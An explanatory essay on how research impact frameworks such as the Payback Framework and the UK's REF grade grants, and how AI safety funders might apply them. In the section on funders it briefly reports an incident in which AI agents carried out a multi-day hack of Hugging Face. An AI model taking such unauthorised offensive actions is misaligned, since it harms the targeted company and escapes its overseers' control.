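# Research impact assessment frameworks and the grading of AI safety grants

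## What does it mean to grade a grant by its impact?

Research impact assessment traces what a piece of research changed outside universities and judges how much the change mattered. Governments, medical charities and research councils do most of it. They fund research in the hope of improving health or policy, and citation counts are little help in judging whether it did. Grading a grant by its impact means determining, once the work is over, what the money changed in the world and rating that change on a scale. Donors who fund AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, could grade their own grants the same way.

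The best-known method comes from health economics. In 1996 Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney asked how to assess the "payback" from health services research, the study of how hospitals and clinics deliver care. Their Payback Framework combines a seven-stage model of the research process with five categories of benefit. Despite its name, it does not measure benefit in money. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) drew on a systematic search that found more than 20 frameworks and 110 studies applying them. Of those studies, 27 used Payback, more than used any other framework.

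Impact assessment came to universities later, and with more at stake. Australia planned a national assessment of societal impact in the mid-2000s but dropped it after a change of government. In the UK, the periodic review of university research, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), first counted impact in 2014, at 20% of the total score. Adam, Ovseiko and colleagues (2018), in *ISRIA statement*, a set of guidelines that grew out of an international school for evaluators, put the funding that follows REF results at about £1.6 billion a year. Roughly £320 million a year therefore depended on the effects of research outside academia.

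### The basic terms

For example, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal body, backed a programme to prevent central line infections and took it nationwide. A central line is a tube that doctors thread into a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can get into the blood along it. A study reviewed in *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* (Raftery, Hanney and Greenhalgh, 2016) reported that infection rates fell by 40% from their starting level.

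An output is something the researchers produce directly, such as a paper or a training manual for nurses. An outcome is what happens when other people use the output, such as hospitals changing how staff insert and look after the lines. Impact, in the narrow sense, is the long-term change that follows, which here is fewer sick patients. RAND's *Health Research Evaluation Frameworks* (Brutscher, Wooding and Grant, 2008) arranges measures in a similar order, from goods and services produced to lasting change.

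Most assessors use the word more broadly, to mean any change or benefit outside academic research to which the research contributed, including preventing harm. The REF's 2014 definition covered changed practices and policies as well as "avoidance of harm". In this broader sense, the hospitals' new routine is an impact even before anyone has counted infections.

Attribution means assigning an effect, or a stated share of it, to one cause. If hospital infections fell by 40% after a programme, saying that the programme produced all of the fall, or half of it, is an attribution. Contribution is a weaker claim, that the programme was one of several causes that mattered. To get from contribution to attribution, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. If hospitals had been getting cleaner on their own and infections would have fallen by 15%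 anyway, the programme deserves credit for 25 of the 40 percentage points.

The published figure cannot settle this, because it compares hospitals with their own past and not with similar hospitals that did not take part. Raftery and colleagues also note that the account seems to come from inside the agency and is not a formal or independent study. They describe similar weaknesses as common in earlier impact studies, which relied heavily on self-reports by researchers and funders and rarely had a control group.

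Grading a grant by its impact requires estimating what would have happened without the grant, as well as what would have happened without the research. If another funder would have paid for the same study, the research may have had a large impact while the grant did very little beyond freeing that funder's money for something else. An evaluator who correctly estimates the impact of the research can therefore still badly overrate the grant.

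Some evaluators think it is too demanding to require evidence for the whole chain. A handbook for social scientists from the London School of Economics, quoted by Greenhalgh and colleagues, defines impact as a "recorded or otherwise auditable occasion of influence" on another person or organisation. It argues that nobody can realistically verify a causal link from one piece of work to a social outcome. A funder who accepts this gets claims that an outsider can check, but they establish little. For example, a record that a health minister read a study doesn't show whether patients benefited.

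### How people use research

Research can influence decisions in different ways, some of which leave better records than others. Most people picture instrumental use, in which a finding directly informs a particular decision, as when a hospital reads the infection study and rewrites its rules for central lines. Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem. Doctors who once regarded such infections as unavoidable in intensive care might come to see each one as a mistake. Symbolic use defends a decision that has already been made, as when a minister cites the study to support a patient-safety campaign they had already settled on.

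Greenhalgh and colleagues report that policymakers use research conceptually or symbolically rather more often than instrumentally. This makes grading harder, because instrumental use is the easiest to document, with a date and a text that quotes the research. *Rethinking Policy Impact*, a review of the literature on the UK system by MacDonogh, Davies and Smith, describes conceptual shifts as capable of opening or closing whole areas of policy but harder to demonstrate than small, visible changes. It adds that outsiders can rarely see how officials reached a decision, so an evaluator may struggle to tell whether a study influenced a minister or was cited only to support a decision already made. Both the researcher and the minister may prefer to say that the study was influential, since the researcher then has an impact to report and the minister appears to have been guided by evidence.

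The same ambiguity would arise with AI. Suppose a government writes a new rule and cites a paper on testing language models for dangerous abilities. The paper may have supplied the test, or officials may have already chosen the test and wanted a source to cite. Or perhaps the paper's real effect came two years earlier, when it persuaded a few officials that such abilities were worth testing for, and no document mentions it.

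### Four purposes, and why they conflict

*Measuring research* (Guthrie, Wamae and colleagues, 2013), a guide to evaluation frameworks and tools, sorts the reasons for assessing research into four groups: allocation, accountability, analysis and advocacy. Allocation means using grades to decide who gets money, as in the REF. Accountability means showing taxpayers or donors what became of their money, which is one purpose of Australia's national research evaluation. Analysis means trying to find out why only some research has effects, so that funders can choose or manage research better. Advocacy means making the case for research to the people who control its budget. Several British studies that calculate an annual rate of return on medical research suit that audience well.

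One assessment can't easily do all of this, because different purposes call for different cases. In one study that Greenhalgh and colleagues summarise, evaluators randomly selected 29 grants from funders of heart and stroke research in Australia, Canada and the UK, and scored each using the Payback categories. Some scored very high and others very low. Because the sample included weak grants, the evaluators could compare them with the strong ones, and they found that contact with practitioners and patients was associated with wider impact. This design suits analysis but not advocacy, since a charity that presented the study to a finance ministry would also be presenting its failures. An advocate wants the best true stories, but a funder who studied only those would learn what successful grants have in common without finding out whether the failures had it too.

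Financial stakes affect what people are willing to tell an evaluator. MacDonogh and colleagues observe that researchers and policymakers can both gain from claiming more instrumental impact than there was, especially when a high grade brings a large financial reward. Evaluators need frank conversations about what went wrong, but these are hard to have with someone whose next grant depends on what they say. Adam and colleagues advise evaluators to tell researchers whenever their answers are likely to affect future funding. This is fair to the researchers, but it also lets them know when to be careful about what they say.

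The purposes also differ in how precisely they require credit to be divided. Research to Action (2024), summarising the RAND guide, says that attribution and contribution matter for accountability and allocation, and that recognising multiple inputs matters less in advocacy. Five charities that supported the same successful trial can all describe it in their annual reports without misleading anyone much. But if the five research groups they paid are competing for a fixed amount of funding and each claims the whole success, the assessor counts it five times.

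Brutscher, Wooding and Grant looked for conflicts of this kind across eight frameworks. Frameworks built for accountability or advocacy tended to measure outputs and early outcomes, while those built to steer research or learn from it tended to measure later effects. The researchers concluded that a framework's objective directly or indirectly affects whether each of its other design choices is appropriate. They acknowledge that eight frameworks are too few to prove this, but it is plausible, because an annual report to donors needs something countable by the end of the year, while learning what works may take ten years.

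### Before the grant and after it

Funders mostly score grants before making them. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges applications on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". Evaluators call this ex ante assessment, as opposed to ex post assessment, which starts when the grant has ended.

Scoring a grant application and grading a finished grant call for different evidence and go wrong in different ways. Someone scoring an application must forecast its impact from the plan, the budget and the applicants' record, and the forecast may be wrong. Someone grading a finished grant knows roughly what happened and must work out how much of it the grant caused. The grade can reward luck rather than good judgment. For example, a funder who backs ten long shots, expecting nine to fail, may have made ten good decisions and will still get nine poor grades.

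So a low grade for one grant is weak evidence that the funder chose badly. Grades across a few hundred grants are much more informative. If the applications that reviewers loved turn out no better than the ones they barely approved, something is wrong with the reviewing, and careful attention to application scores would not have revealed it. Grading by impact takes preparation. The 40% figure, for example, could not have been calculated without a starting infection rate. The Research Forum's evaluation guidelines for foundations recommend recording a baseline when a project begins and arranging then to collect whatever a later evaluation will need.

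### The funders, and what they are trying to buy

Private donors pay for a good deal of AI safety work, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

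Outside counts differ somewhat. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a charity that also makes grants in the field, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million over 232 grants, because it also counts a second fund for catastrophic risks. It warns that the public grants database omits several very large awards, including the one to Resolution. Anyone grading the portfolio from outside would therefore start with an incomplete list.

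The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019. Manifund puts the fund's total at $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Nearly all of the 2026 money came from one main round, which recommended 115 grants. Moskovitz joined that round as a second funder and is contributing about $29 million. His money now reaches the field by two routes, which can make it harder to tell what would have happened without a particular grant.

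The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller still, and many of its grants went to individual researchers. It announced in August 2026 that it was closing and would spend its last $2.8 million or so. Manifund lists a Transformative AI Fund as the fund's continuation, with $1.2 million given in 2025 and about $4 million expected for 2026. Newer funders may soon give more than both of the smaller funds. Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 and $200 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

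These sums measure inputs. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures "a proxy", and only for how many promising opportunities it has found. Health funders can sometimes do better because they have a unit for outcomes. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite an analysis of 28 large clinical trials that a US institute for neurological disease had funded for $335 million. It estimated that the trials produced 470,000 QALYs within ten years, or about $700 of research money per QALY. The estimate is shaky because it assumes that the trials prompted every change in how doctors used the treatments, and the necessary data existed for only eight of the 28. Still, people who dispute the figure can agree on what it measures.

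AI safety has no agreed unit of this sort. One grant may produce a method for detecting deceptive model outputs, another a group of newly trained researchers, and a third a clause in a statute. The obvious common measure, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, can't be observed, and informed people disagree about the starting probability by a factor of ten or more.

The other difficulty is that these donors largely want to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI, which has no known rate. The infection programme also prevented harm, but evaluators could see the effect because infections had been occurring at a known rate. If the catastrophe never comes, the grant may have helped, somebody else's work may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared, and waiting longer will not by itself separate these explanations. Evaluators could count lesser accidents,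 such as one Coefficient Giving mentions in which OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it is far from clear that fewer such incidents would mean a lower chance of catastrophe. In practice a grader has to look at earlier and smaller events, such as a company changing how it tests its models, and then argue separately that they make the catastrophe less likely.

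## How does the Payback Framework score a research grant?

The Payback Framework splits the path from a research idea to its final effects into stages, so an assessor can give a grant credit for the stages it completed even when its final effects can't be observed. *The 'Payback Framework' explained* (Donovan and Hanney, 2011) presents it as a common structure in which assessors look for the same things in every grant, so they can compare the resulting records. A panel then reads the records and gives them numerical ratings.

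### From the choice of topic to the final outcome

*Proposed methods for reviewing the outcomes of health research* (Hanney, Grant and colleagues, 2004) sets out a version of the model for the Arthritis Research Campaign (ARC), a British medical charity. This version has stages numbered 0 to 6 and two "interfaces" where researchers deal with funders or possible users of their work.

Suppose the charity pays a physiotherapist to test an exercise class for people with arthritic knees. Ten years later, an assessor begins at stage 0, the choice of topic, and asks where the idea came from. The physiotherapist may have noticed that patients who kept moving had less pain, or the health service may have wanted to know whether such a class would help. At the first interface, project selection, the idea becomes a proposal and the charity decides whether to pay for it. The charity's files may show that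 its reviewers made the physiotherapist change the plan.

Stage 1 covers the inputs, such as money from other funders, the team's experience and the existing knowledge it could build on. Stage 2 is the research itself. If half the patients dropped out of the class, the assessor records that, because it may explain why nobody used the findings. Stage 3 covers primary outputs, such as papers, newly trained researchers and questions for later studies.

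The second interface is dissemination, which takes more effort than publishing a paper. The physiotherapist might give talks, write a summary for family doctors or run study days for colleagues. Stage 4 covers secondary outputs, meaning policies and products that draw on the research. Hanney and colleagues interpret policy very broadly, to include national guidelines, training curricula and rules that one hospital's managers adopt. At stage 5, practitioners and the public change what they do. Physiotherapists offer the class and patients attend. Stage 6 is the final outcome, which here means less pain, easier movement and perhaps fewer days off work.

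The model includes feedback loops. If the class fails for patients over 80, that finding joins the general stock of knowledge and may become stage 0 of someone else's project. Research can also skip a stage, as when clinicians read a paper and change their practice before any guideline exists.

The early stages hold most of the evidence about the counterfactual, though an assessor in a hurry might leave them out because they contain no benefits. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that the framework encourages assessors to establish what was already known when the funder commissioned the work, and what else was going on in the field. If three other teams were already testing exercise classes, the physiotherapist's trial probably changed less than its later fame suggests.

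### The five categories of benefit

The first category is knowledge production, which mostly means publications. Assessors can count them, look at citations or check whether a systematic review judged the study sound. The second category is benefits to future research, including better-targeted studies, trained people and careers. Hanney and colleagues give a reason for counting careers that also applies to other fields. The arthritis charity wanted a strong pool of researchers so that its subject could win a fair share of money from larger, general funders.

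The third category is informing policy and product development. *Assessing the impact of healthcare research*, a review of frameworks, lists the category's original 1996 version as "political and administrative benefits". Adding products made sense for ARC, a charity that funded a good deal of laboratory science. Most people close to ARC named the same success, anti-TNF therapy for rheumatoid arthritis, which grew out of work by Marc Feldmann and Ravinder Maini at an institute ARC supported.

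The last two categories are health benefits and broader economic benefits. Health benefits include healthier patients, better care and savings, though an assessor has to check that a saving is real and that the cost has not moved to another budget. Economic benefits include jobs, profits and exports from new drugs or devices, and the work that healthier people can do. Hanney and colleagues warn that including this work can count the same recovery twice, once as health and once as production. It also favours research on people of working age over research on diseases whose worst-affected patients have often retired.

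The categories correspond loosely to the stages. Knowledge and benefits to future research belong to stage 3, policies and products to stage 4, and health and economic gains to stage 6. Stage 5, adoption, has no category of its own. Assessors still collect evidence on whether clinicians changed their behaviour, but they treat this change as a step towards better health.

Keeping the categories separate lets an assessor describe an uneven result that a single overall grade would hide. In one of ARC's pilot cases, companies had done considerable further work based on the research but had not developed a product. The grant could get a lot of credit for informing later research and very little for anything after that.

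### Sixteen arthritis grants

ARC spent almost £22 million in 2001–02 and wanted to know what its research had achieved. It approached RAND Europe, a research organisation, which worked with the framework's originators on a study of 16 grants. They chose grants from 1990 to 1994 because more recent research might not have had time to affect patients, and the charity had only paper records, possibly incomplete, for older grants.

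The evaluators planned to choose their sample deliberately rather than at random. It would cover four kinds of funding (institute grants, programme grants, project grants and fellowships) and three kinds of researcher (laboratory scientists, clinicians and allied health professionals such as physiotherapists). They would rank researchers by the standing of the journals they published in, draw up shortlists from the top tenth and the middle of the range, and consult a committee of the charity on the final choice. Hanney and colleagues defended this approach by arguing that a few studies usually produce most of the impact, so a sample that ignored this might find little.

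For each grant, the evaluators read the application, the referees' comments and the final report. They held about three interviews, beginning with the research team and asking each person who else might know how the findings had been used. Bibliometric analysts, who study publication records, counted citations and noted which funders each paper acknowledged. The evaluators wrote up each case under headings taken from the framework's stages and sent the draft to the lead researcher for comment.

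Using several sources mattered because none was complete. In one pilot case, a database search turned up a clinical guideline that cited the project. The research team had not known about it, so a survey of the lead researchers would have missed it. In another case, it took interviews to discover that local guidelines were drawing on the research, which a search of national documents could easily have missed.

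RAND's *The Returns from Arthritis Research Volume 1* reports that the payback from the research was diverse. It concludes that researchers drive the movement of findings into use and that short, focused project grants provide value. Researchers also made good use of flexibility in their funding.

These findings are useful leads for a charity, but 16 grants are too few to support much firmer conclusions. The grants covered four kinds of funding and three kinds of researcher, so there was barely more than one grant for each of the 12 combinations. Good results for project grants might be due to the particular people who held them rather than the type of funding. The finding about researchers also deserves some caution, because the interviews started with the research team and reached everyone else through introductions. People who used the work without meeting the team would have been harder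 to find.

The sample is also a problem for a funder that wants to know its success rate. The shortlists left out researchers who published in the weakest journals, so the study could not show what fraction of ARC's grants achieved nothing. This selection suited the study's stated aim of finding "good news stories" for fundraising better than its stated aim of learning which factors help research reach patients.

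Detailed case studies were also too slow for a charity to repeat across everything it funded. ARC later moved to a tick-box web questionnaire. *Mapping the impact*, by Wooding, Nason and colleagues, reports that most researchers completed it in less than an hour. The questionnaire let the charity compare returns across its whole portfolio, but it captured much less detail than case studies, and the researchers answering it had an interest in looking successful.

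### From a write-up to a number

A case study may run to many pages, and a funder with 30 of them needs some way to tell the strong grants from the weak ones. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, which reports the three-country study of 29 heart and stroke grants, gives the fullest description of how to do this. The researchers had tried to quantify payback in earlier sets of case studies and had recognised limitations in their methods, so they took a different approach in this study.

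The organisers recruited a panel of nine, with a member of the research team from each country and some independent experts. Members received tables summarising each case and its payback, the citation analysis and comments from peer reviewers, and they could consult the full case studies. The organisers withheld the researchers' own estimates of their payback because they wanted an independent judgement. Each member then rated every grant from 0 to 9 in each of five categories. A 0 meant no payback, and a 1 meant the least payback in the set.

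The physiotherapist's trial might get a 4 for knowledge, a 3 for future research, a 7 for policy, a 6 for health and a 1 for the economy. These ratings are relative, so the 7 means the trial was rated well above most of the other grants on policy, but it doesn't measure how much policy changed. If the same trial had been rated alongside 28 grants that each led to a rewritten national guideline, it might have got a 2 for policy. A funder therefore can't compare its scores with another funder's, or with its own from an earlier round, unless the same panel rates both sets of grants together.

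Adding the five ratings would create another problem, because it treats a point in any category as worth the same. The trial's total is 21, but a laboratory project with a 9 for knowledge, a 9 for future research and a 3 for policy would also get 21. A funder who concludes that the two grants did equally well is assuming that a point for knowledge is worth the same as a point for health. Some funders might believe this, but they should decide it openly rather than assume it by default when they add the ratings.

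A panel can avoid relative ratings by fixing in advance what each score means. A recent example comes from Thailand, where public insurers use a National List of Essential Medicines to decide which drugs to cover. A committee commissions economic evaluations of candidate drugs, then approves or rejects each drug. In *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, Thathong, Udomaksorn and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted Payback Framework to all 68 evaluations from 2010 to 2018 that had reached a decision. They scored four of the five categories from 0 to 4. The rules for three of them were as follows.

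| Score | Informing policy | Knowledge production | Health sector benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Decision matched the study's result, within 3 years | International peer-reviewed journal | First medicine evaluated for the condition |
| 3 | Decision matched, in 4–6 years | Thai peer-reviewed journal | First medicine of its chemical subgroup for the condition |
| 2 | Decision did not match, within 3 years | Conference paper or academic presentation | Second medicine evaluated for the condition |
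| 1 | Decision did not match, in 4–6 years | Internal technical report | Second medicine of its chemical subgroup for the condition |
| 0 | Decision took more than 6 years | No full report | Later medicine of the subgroup, or an existing use |
| Average | 3.34 | 1.87 | 2.54 |

The fourth, capacity building, depended on how many organisations took part and whether students or practitioners were involved, and averaged 1.97. One researcher assigned the scores, a second checked them and a panel of three experts confirmed them. Earlier Payback panels had used two rounds of rating with a structured discussion, but here the rules left little to discuss, and anyone with the dates and documents should arrive at much the same score.

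The drawback is that the scores measure something other than impact. A study gets a 4 for policy if the committee's decision quickly agreed with it, even if the committee would have rejected the drug anyway. A study could get a 2 if the committee read it closely and then approved the drug for patients who had no alternative. The health score matches its name even less. It depends on how new the medicine was, not on the committee's decision, so a rejected medicine can get full marks. The researchers call it a proxy for novelty, not a direct measure of clinical benefit.

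They handled the fifth category, economic benefit, in money. For an approved drug they calculated the net monetary benefit:

Net monetary benefit = (extra QALYs per patient × patients × threshold) − (extra cost per patient × patients)

The threshold is the price Thailand officially considers reasonable for one QALY, 160,000 baht (about $5,100). For example, a drug that gives each patient half a QALY produces health worth 80,000 baht. If it costs an extra 100,000 baht per patient and 1,000 patients take it, the net benefit is minus 20 million baht.

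Of the 21 drugs the committee approved, 12 had a negative result. In each of these cases the committee had recorded other grounds for approval, such as the severity of the disease or a lack of alternatives. The benefit was also spread very unevenly. Among the studies that looked at patients' whole lifetimes, 14 with large patient groups accounted for 93.6% of the benefit, so a funder's total for this category would mostly reflect how common the diseases are.

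Small grants may not leave enough evidence for any scale to work well. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* tried the framework on four Australian projects worth between A$134,000 and A$156,000 each. The assessors held two to four interviews per project and had citation data for only two of the four.

### The NHS Health Technology Assessment programme

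The Health Technology Assessment programme of the UK's National Health Service (NHS) has funded research since 1993 into whether treatments, tests and ways of organising care are effective and worth their cost. Hanney, Buxton and colleagues reported on the programme's first ten years in *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme* (2007). They surveyed the lead researchers on all the projects, then examined 16 projects in detail using documents, citation data and interviews.

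Greenhalgh and colleagues report that 73% of projects in the survey had affected policy and 42% had affected behaviour. The 16 case studies varied considerably in how much impact they had and how it came about. Policy impact was highest where the programme had commissioned a study for a "policy customer" such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use.

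A survey of another funder's researchers shows how much these percentages depend on the kind of research. Evaluators surveyed 242 researchers supported by Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation, and only 10% reported a change in policy, though 29% expected one. Many of the NHS programme's studies began with an official who had a decision to make, while the Australian charity also paid for basic science, and many of its projects had only recently finished. The sevenfold difference in policy impact therefore doesn't show that the NHS programme chose its projects seven times better.

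The policy customers also make the 73% harder to interpret. When NICE asks for a report and then uses it, the instrumental use is clear, and the path from request to use is short enough to document. But NICE would have had to decide about the treatment even without the report, so the report's impact is whatever it changed about the decision. A survey that asks researchers whether they affected policy doesn't measure that change.

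*The impact of the National Institute for Health Research Health Technology Assessment programme*, a later assessment covering 2003 to 2013, found effects on patients, health policy, clinical practice, the research system, industry and the economy. It attributed these effects to the quality of the research, good governance, a focus on NHS priorities and close relationships with policymakers. The last two factors agree with the 2007 finding about policy customers.

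Both assessments are favourable, but a narrower test gave less favourable results. Raftery and colleagues looked for randomised trials that had played a major role in stopping the use of a new technology and found very few. The few from the NHS programme that may have done so were outliers. This is consistent with the 73%, since informing a policy is a much lower standard than ending a practice, but it suggests that a funder should ask what a "yes" to policy impact usually means.

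Raftery and colleagues nevertheless supported the programme's continued use of Payback. Hanney co-wrote that review, so the recommendation is not entirely independent. The framework's popularity is easier to verify, since each of its rivals appeared in fewer than ten of the review's 110 studies.

### Is the model too linear?

Critics of Payback and similar models object that research seldom leads straight from idea to benefit. Officials and researchers talk for years, ideas change as they pass back and forth, and the same finding may matter to different people at different times. Dutch evaluators saw such models as linear and deterministic and built an alternative, which maps the contacts between researchers and the people who might use their work. Greenhalgh and colleagues call it elegant in theory but note that it was little used in health research, perhaps because it is complex and makes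 projects hard to compare.

Hanney and colleagues accept the description but deny that it is a serious problem for the framework. They write that reality is "much more complicated" than the diagram, with considerable feedback, and that the benefits can't be tied neatly to particular stages. The model is meant to help people carry out assessments, and they don't claim that it shows precisely how people use research.

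It seems reasonable for the Payback Framework to list its stages in order, even if a project did not follow that order. Survey results suggest that research does not pass through the stages one at a time. If it did, some projects would drop out at each stage, and fewer would reach patients than reached policy. But Raftery and colleagues report that when the charity Action Medical Research surveyed its former fellows, 30% claimed an impact on clinical guidelines, 42% on clinical practice or services and 46% on patients. Clinicians may have acted on the research before anyone wrote a guideline, which the framework allows for. Or researchers may claim more where claims are harder to check. The survey relied entirely on what the fellows reported, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

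Another weakness, which the reply doesn't deal with, is that Payback usually starts with one grant and follows it forwards. If several grants together built up a team's reputation, the individual assessments may all miss the combined effect, and Greenhalgh and colleagues warn that such models may systematically underestimate programmes of research. One remedy is to work backwards as well. A study of research on health visiting, the NHS service in which nurses visit families with young children, started with 30 policy documents and looked for research that had informed them. This approach can find influence that no researcher knew about, but in this study it was not always clear what part the research had played.

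### The Canadian framework and the Research Impact Framework

The Canadian Academy of Health Sciences developed the most widely used adaptation of Payback, which appears in six of the 110 studies. An international panel drew it up, and 28 Canadian organisations endorsed it. The panel called it a "systems approach" that takes more account of influences outside the direct path from research to benefit. It keeps five categories and adds a menu of 66 measures. Users choose the measures that suit the research and the level they are assessing, from one researcher to a whole country. The framework also puts decisions by policymakers and by individual clinicians into one category, whereas Payback records them separately. In a Catalan study that used the framework, 40 of 70 researchers said their results had changed decisions. Of these 40, 29 meant changes in clinical practice and at most 16 meant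 organisational or policy changes, so the combined figure is a poor measure of influence on policy. Greenhalgh and colleagues expect the framework to take at least as much work as Payback.

The Research Impact Framework is a light checklist that academics designed for researchers who want to identify the effects of their own work and have no training in evaluation. It covers effects on research, on policy and practice, and on services, and it is broader than Payback because it adds a category for effects on society, with seven subdivisions. In a pilot with 11 projects, interviewers talked to the researchers, consulted documents and wrote a one-page account of each project, which the researcher then checked. The researchers took to it readily, though the pilot was small and took place within the designers' own research group. Seven of the 110 studies used the checklist, mostly alongside another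 framework. Its designers did not intend it for formal assessments by outsiders, but a funder could reasonably ask grantees to fill it in before an interview and use their answers as a list of claims to check.

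## How does the Research Excellence Framework grade impact?

The Research Excellence Framework works backwards from an effect, unlike a Payback assessment, which follows a grant forwards. A university department picks something that has already changed outside academia and writes a short account tracing the change to its own research. A panel of experts then grades the account.

UK universities have been through the Research Excellence Framework (REF) twice, in 2014 and 2021, and are now preparing for a third round. Under the overview of the rules from REF 2029 (2025), which became final in November 2026, they have until 24 November 2028 to submit. Panels will assess the submissions during 2029, and the results will come out that December. Each of the 34 subject areas has its own panel, and four main panels oversee them. The rules use the term "submitting unit" for the group of staff a university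 enters in one subject, which is usually roughly the same as a department.

Impact counts for 25% of a department's result. Research outputs, such as papers and books, count for 55%, and the other 20% depends on the department's strategy and how well it supports its people and their research. According to a University of St Andrews guide, impact also counted for 25% in 2021, when outputs counted for 60% and the research environment for 15%. In 2014 impact counted for 20%. The results help decide how the funding bodies divide about £2 billion a year, so roughly £500 million a year depends on impact grades. Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link* reports that Research England, one of the four funding bodies, expects to introduce a simpler formula for linking funding to grades as soon as the 2029 results are out.

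### What a department submits

REF 2029 (2025) set out the detailed rules on impact in December 2025, with a warning that small revisions might follow. The number of case studies depends on a department's full-time-equivalent research staff. The last column of this table gives the ratio of these two numbers.

| Research staff | Case studies required | Staff per case study |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1 or 2 | Up to 10 |
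| 10 to 19.99 | 2 | 5–10 |
| 20 to 39.99 | 3 | 7–13 |
| 40 to 59.99 | 4 | 10–15 |
| 60 to 89.99 | 5 | 12–18 |
| 90 to 119.99 | 6 | 15–20 |
| 120 to 169.99 | 7 | 17–24 |
| 170 or more | 8, plus 1 for each further 50 staff | 21 or more |

Under the guidance, universities should choose their strongest examples, which don't have to represent the department's research as a whole. Large departments would probably get better grades than small ones as a result, even if the researchers in both were equally likely to change something important. A department of 150 people needs seven good case studies and can pick them from everything its researchers have done, while a department of 12 has to find two.

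A department can't submit extra cases, and each required case it doesn't submit is graded "unclassified", which is worth nothing, so submitting a weak case is better than submitting none in its place. The smallest departments used to need two cases and now need only one. REF 2029 encourages them to submit two anyway, but submitting one often gives a better result. If a department of eight people has one outstanding case and one mediocre case, submitting both would halve the share of its impact work graded at the top level.

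The template has three main parts, which together can't exceed 2,200 words. The first summarises the impact in about 100 words, the second describes the underpinning research in about 600, and the third uses about 1,500 to explain how the research led to the impact, who benefited, how much and when. The structure is the same as in 2021, when the limit was five pages and the average case ran to about 2,000 words. If the physiotherapist who tested an exercise class for arthritic knees worked at a British university, her department might use the final part to explain how clinics heard about the class, how many now offer it and what happened to their patients' pain.

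The department also lists up to six pieces of research and up to ten outside sources that could confirm its claims, such as official reports or statements from people who used the work. Panel members don't normally look at these sources. REF 2029 will audit a proportion of cases, and a panel can request an audit, but otherwise members must judge the case as written. They may not follow links, gather further material or fill gaps from their own knowledge of the field.

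The panel therefore grades most claims without seeing the evidence for them. The threat of an audit should discourage departments from inventing claims, but it does less to stop them from using true facts to exaggerate the research's importance. The method can also miss impact. In the arthritis study, evaluators found a clinical guideline that had cited a project without the research team knowing. Nobody does a search like that for the REF, so the panel won't hear about effects that a department hasn't noticed.

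A university can submit a case that contains confidential information if the organisation concerned agrees, and can ask REF 2029 to withhold some or all of the case from publication. Assessors with the right clearance review cases that have a government security classification. A department could therefore still get credit for helping a company or ministry fix a weakness it didn't want to make public.

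If an outside organisation paid for the underpinning research, the department must enter the funder's name, the grant number and the amount on the form. REF 2029 collects this information so that funders can track what their grants led to, and panels won't routinely see it. A charity that has supported British university research could search the published database for cases that name it.

### The test for "underpinned by"

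Every case has to show that the department's research "underpinned" the impact, which REF 2029 defines as making a "distinct and material contribution" to it. This means that the impact would not have happened, or would have been "significantly reduced", without the research. If the panel decides that the research made no such contribution, it grades the case unclassified, however important the impact was.

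In the earlier example, a government rule cites a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The department that produced the paper should pass if officials had no workable test until they read it, and fail if they had already chosen the test and only wanted a source to cite. The rule and the citation look the same either way, so the department has to explain how the research made a difference, probably with a statement from one of the officials.

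This is a fairly lenient counterfactual test. A department doesn't have to quantify its share of the credit, and the definition leaves open how large a reduction is "significant". In the hospital infection example, where infections fell by 40% and might have fallen by 15% anyway, the research behind the programme would surely pass. If they would have fallen by 35% anyway, it is harder to say whether the research should pass, and the panel has to use its judgement.

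The definition also doesn't specify what to assume about other researchers. If officials happened to read a department's paper when another team was about to publish almost the same result, the department could still reasonably argue that the impact depended on its research. A donor would want to know about the other team, and also whether the research would have gone ahead without the grant, which isn't part of the REF test.

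Under the rules, research can lead to impact by several routes. If one department's findings shape another department's research, which then changes something outside academia, both departments can claim the impact. A department can also claim impact when a company picks up its idea without the university's help. Expert advice counts if the advice, or the researcher's appointment to give it, was based at least partly on the department's research.

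In 2014 and 2021, the research also had to be good enough to earn at least two stars for research quality. REF 2029 has dropped this requirement. The work now only has to meet the REF's definition of research, and it doesn't have to be a printed academic paper. According to REF 2029, the old threshold was a burden and excluded valuable local research.

Poor research can be very influential, and the old quality threshold gave panels a reason to reject a case built on a weak study even if a government had acted on it. The new rules drop that threshold, so an influential but badly designed study can pass the test for underpinning research. The panel might still mark the case down if the policy turned out badly, but the department writes the 2,200-word account and is unlikely to dwell on that.

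### What counts and what doesn't

REF 2029's definition of impact covers any "effect on, change or benefit to" society, the economy, policy, health, the environment and several other areas, as long as it happens outside academia. The change can be in what people do or in what they know or believe, so both instrumental and conceptual use qualify. The definition also includes reducing or preventing "harm, risk, cost or other negative effects", so a safety measure can be an impact in its own right.

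The REF doesn't count effects on academic research as impact, because it rewards contributions to knowledge elsewhere in the assessment. If a computer science department publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, it can't claim impact from 200 university groups adopting it, but it may have a strong case if one company uses the method to decide whether to release a product. The Payback Framework would record the university groups' use of the method under benefits to future research. The REF does count effects on students and teaching, including at the department's own university.

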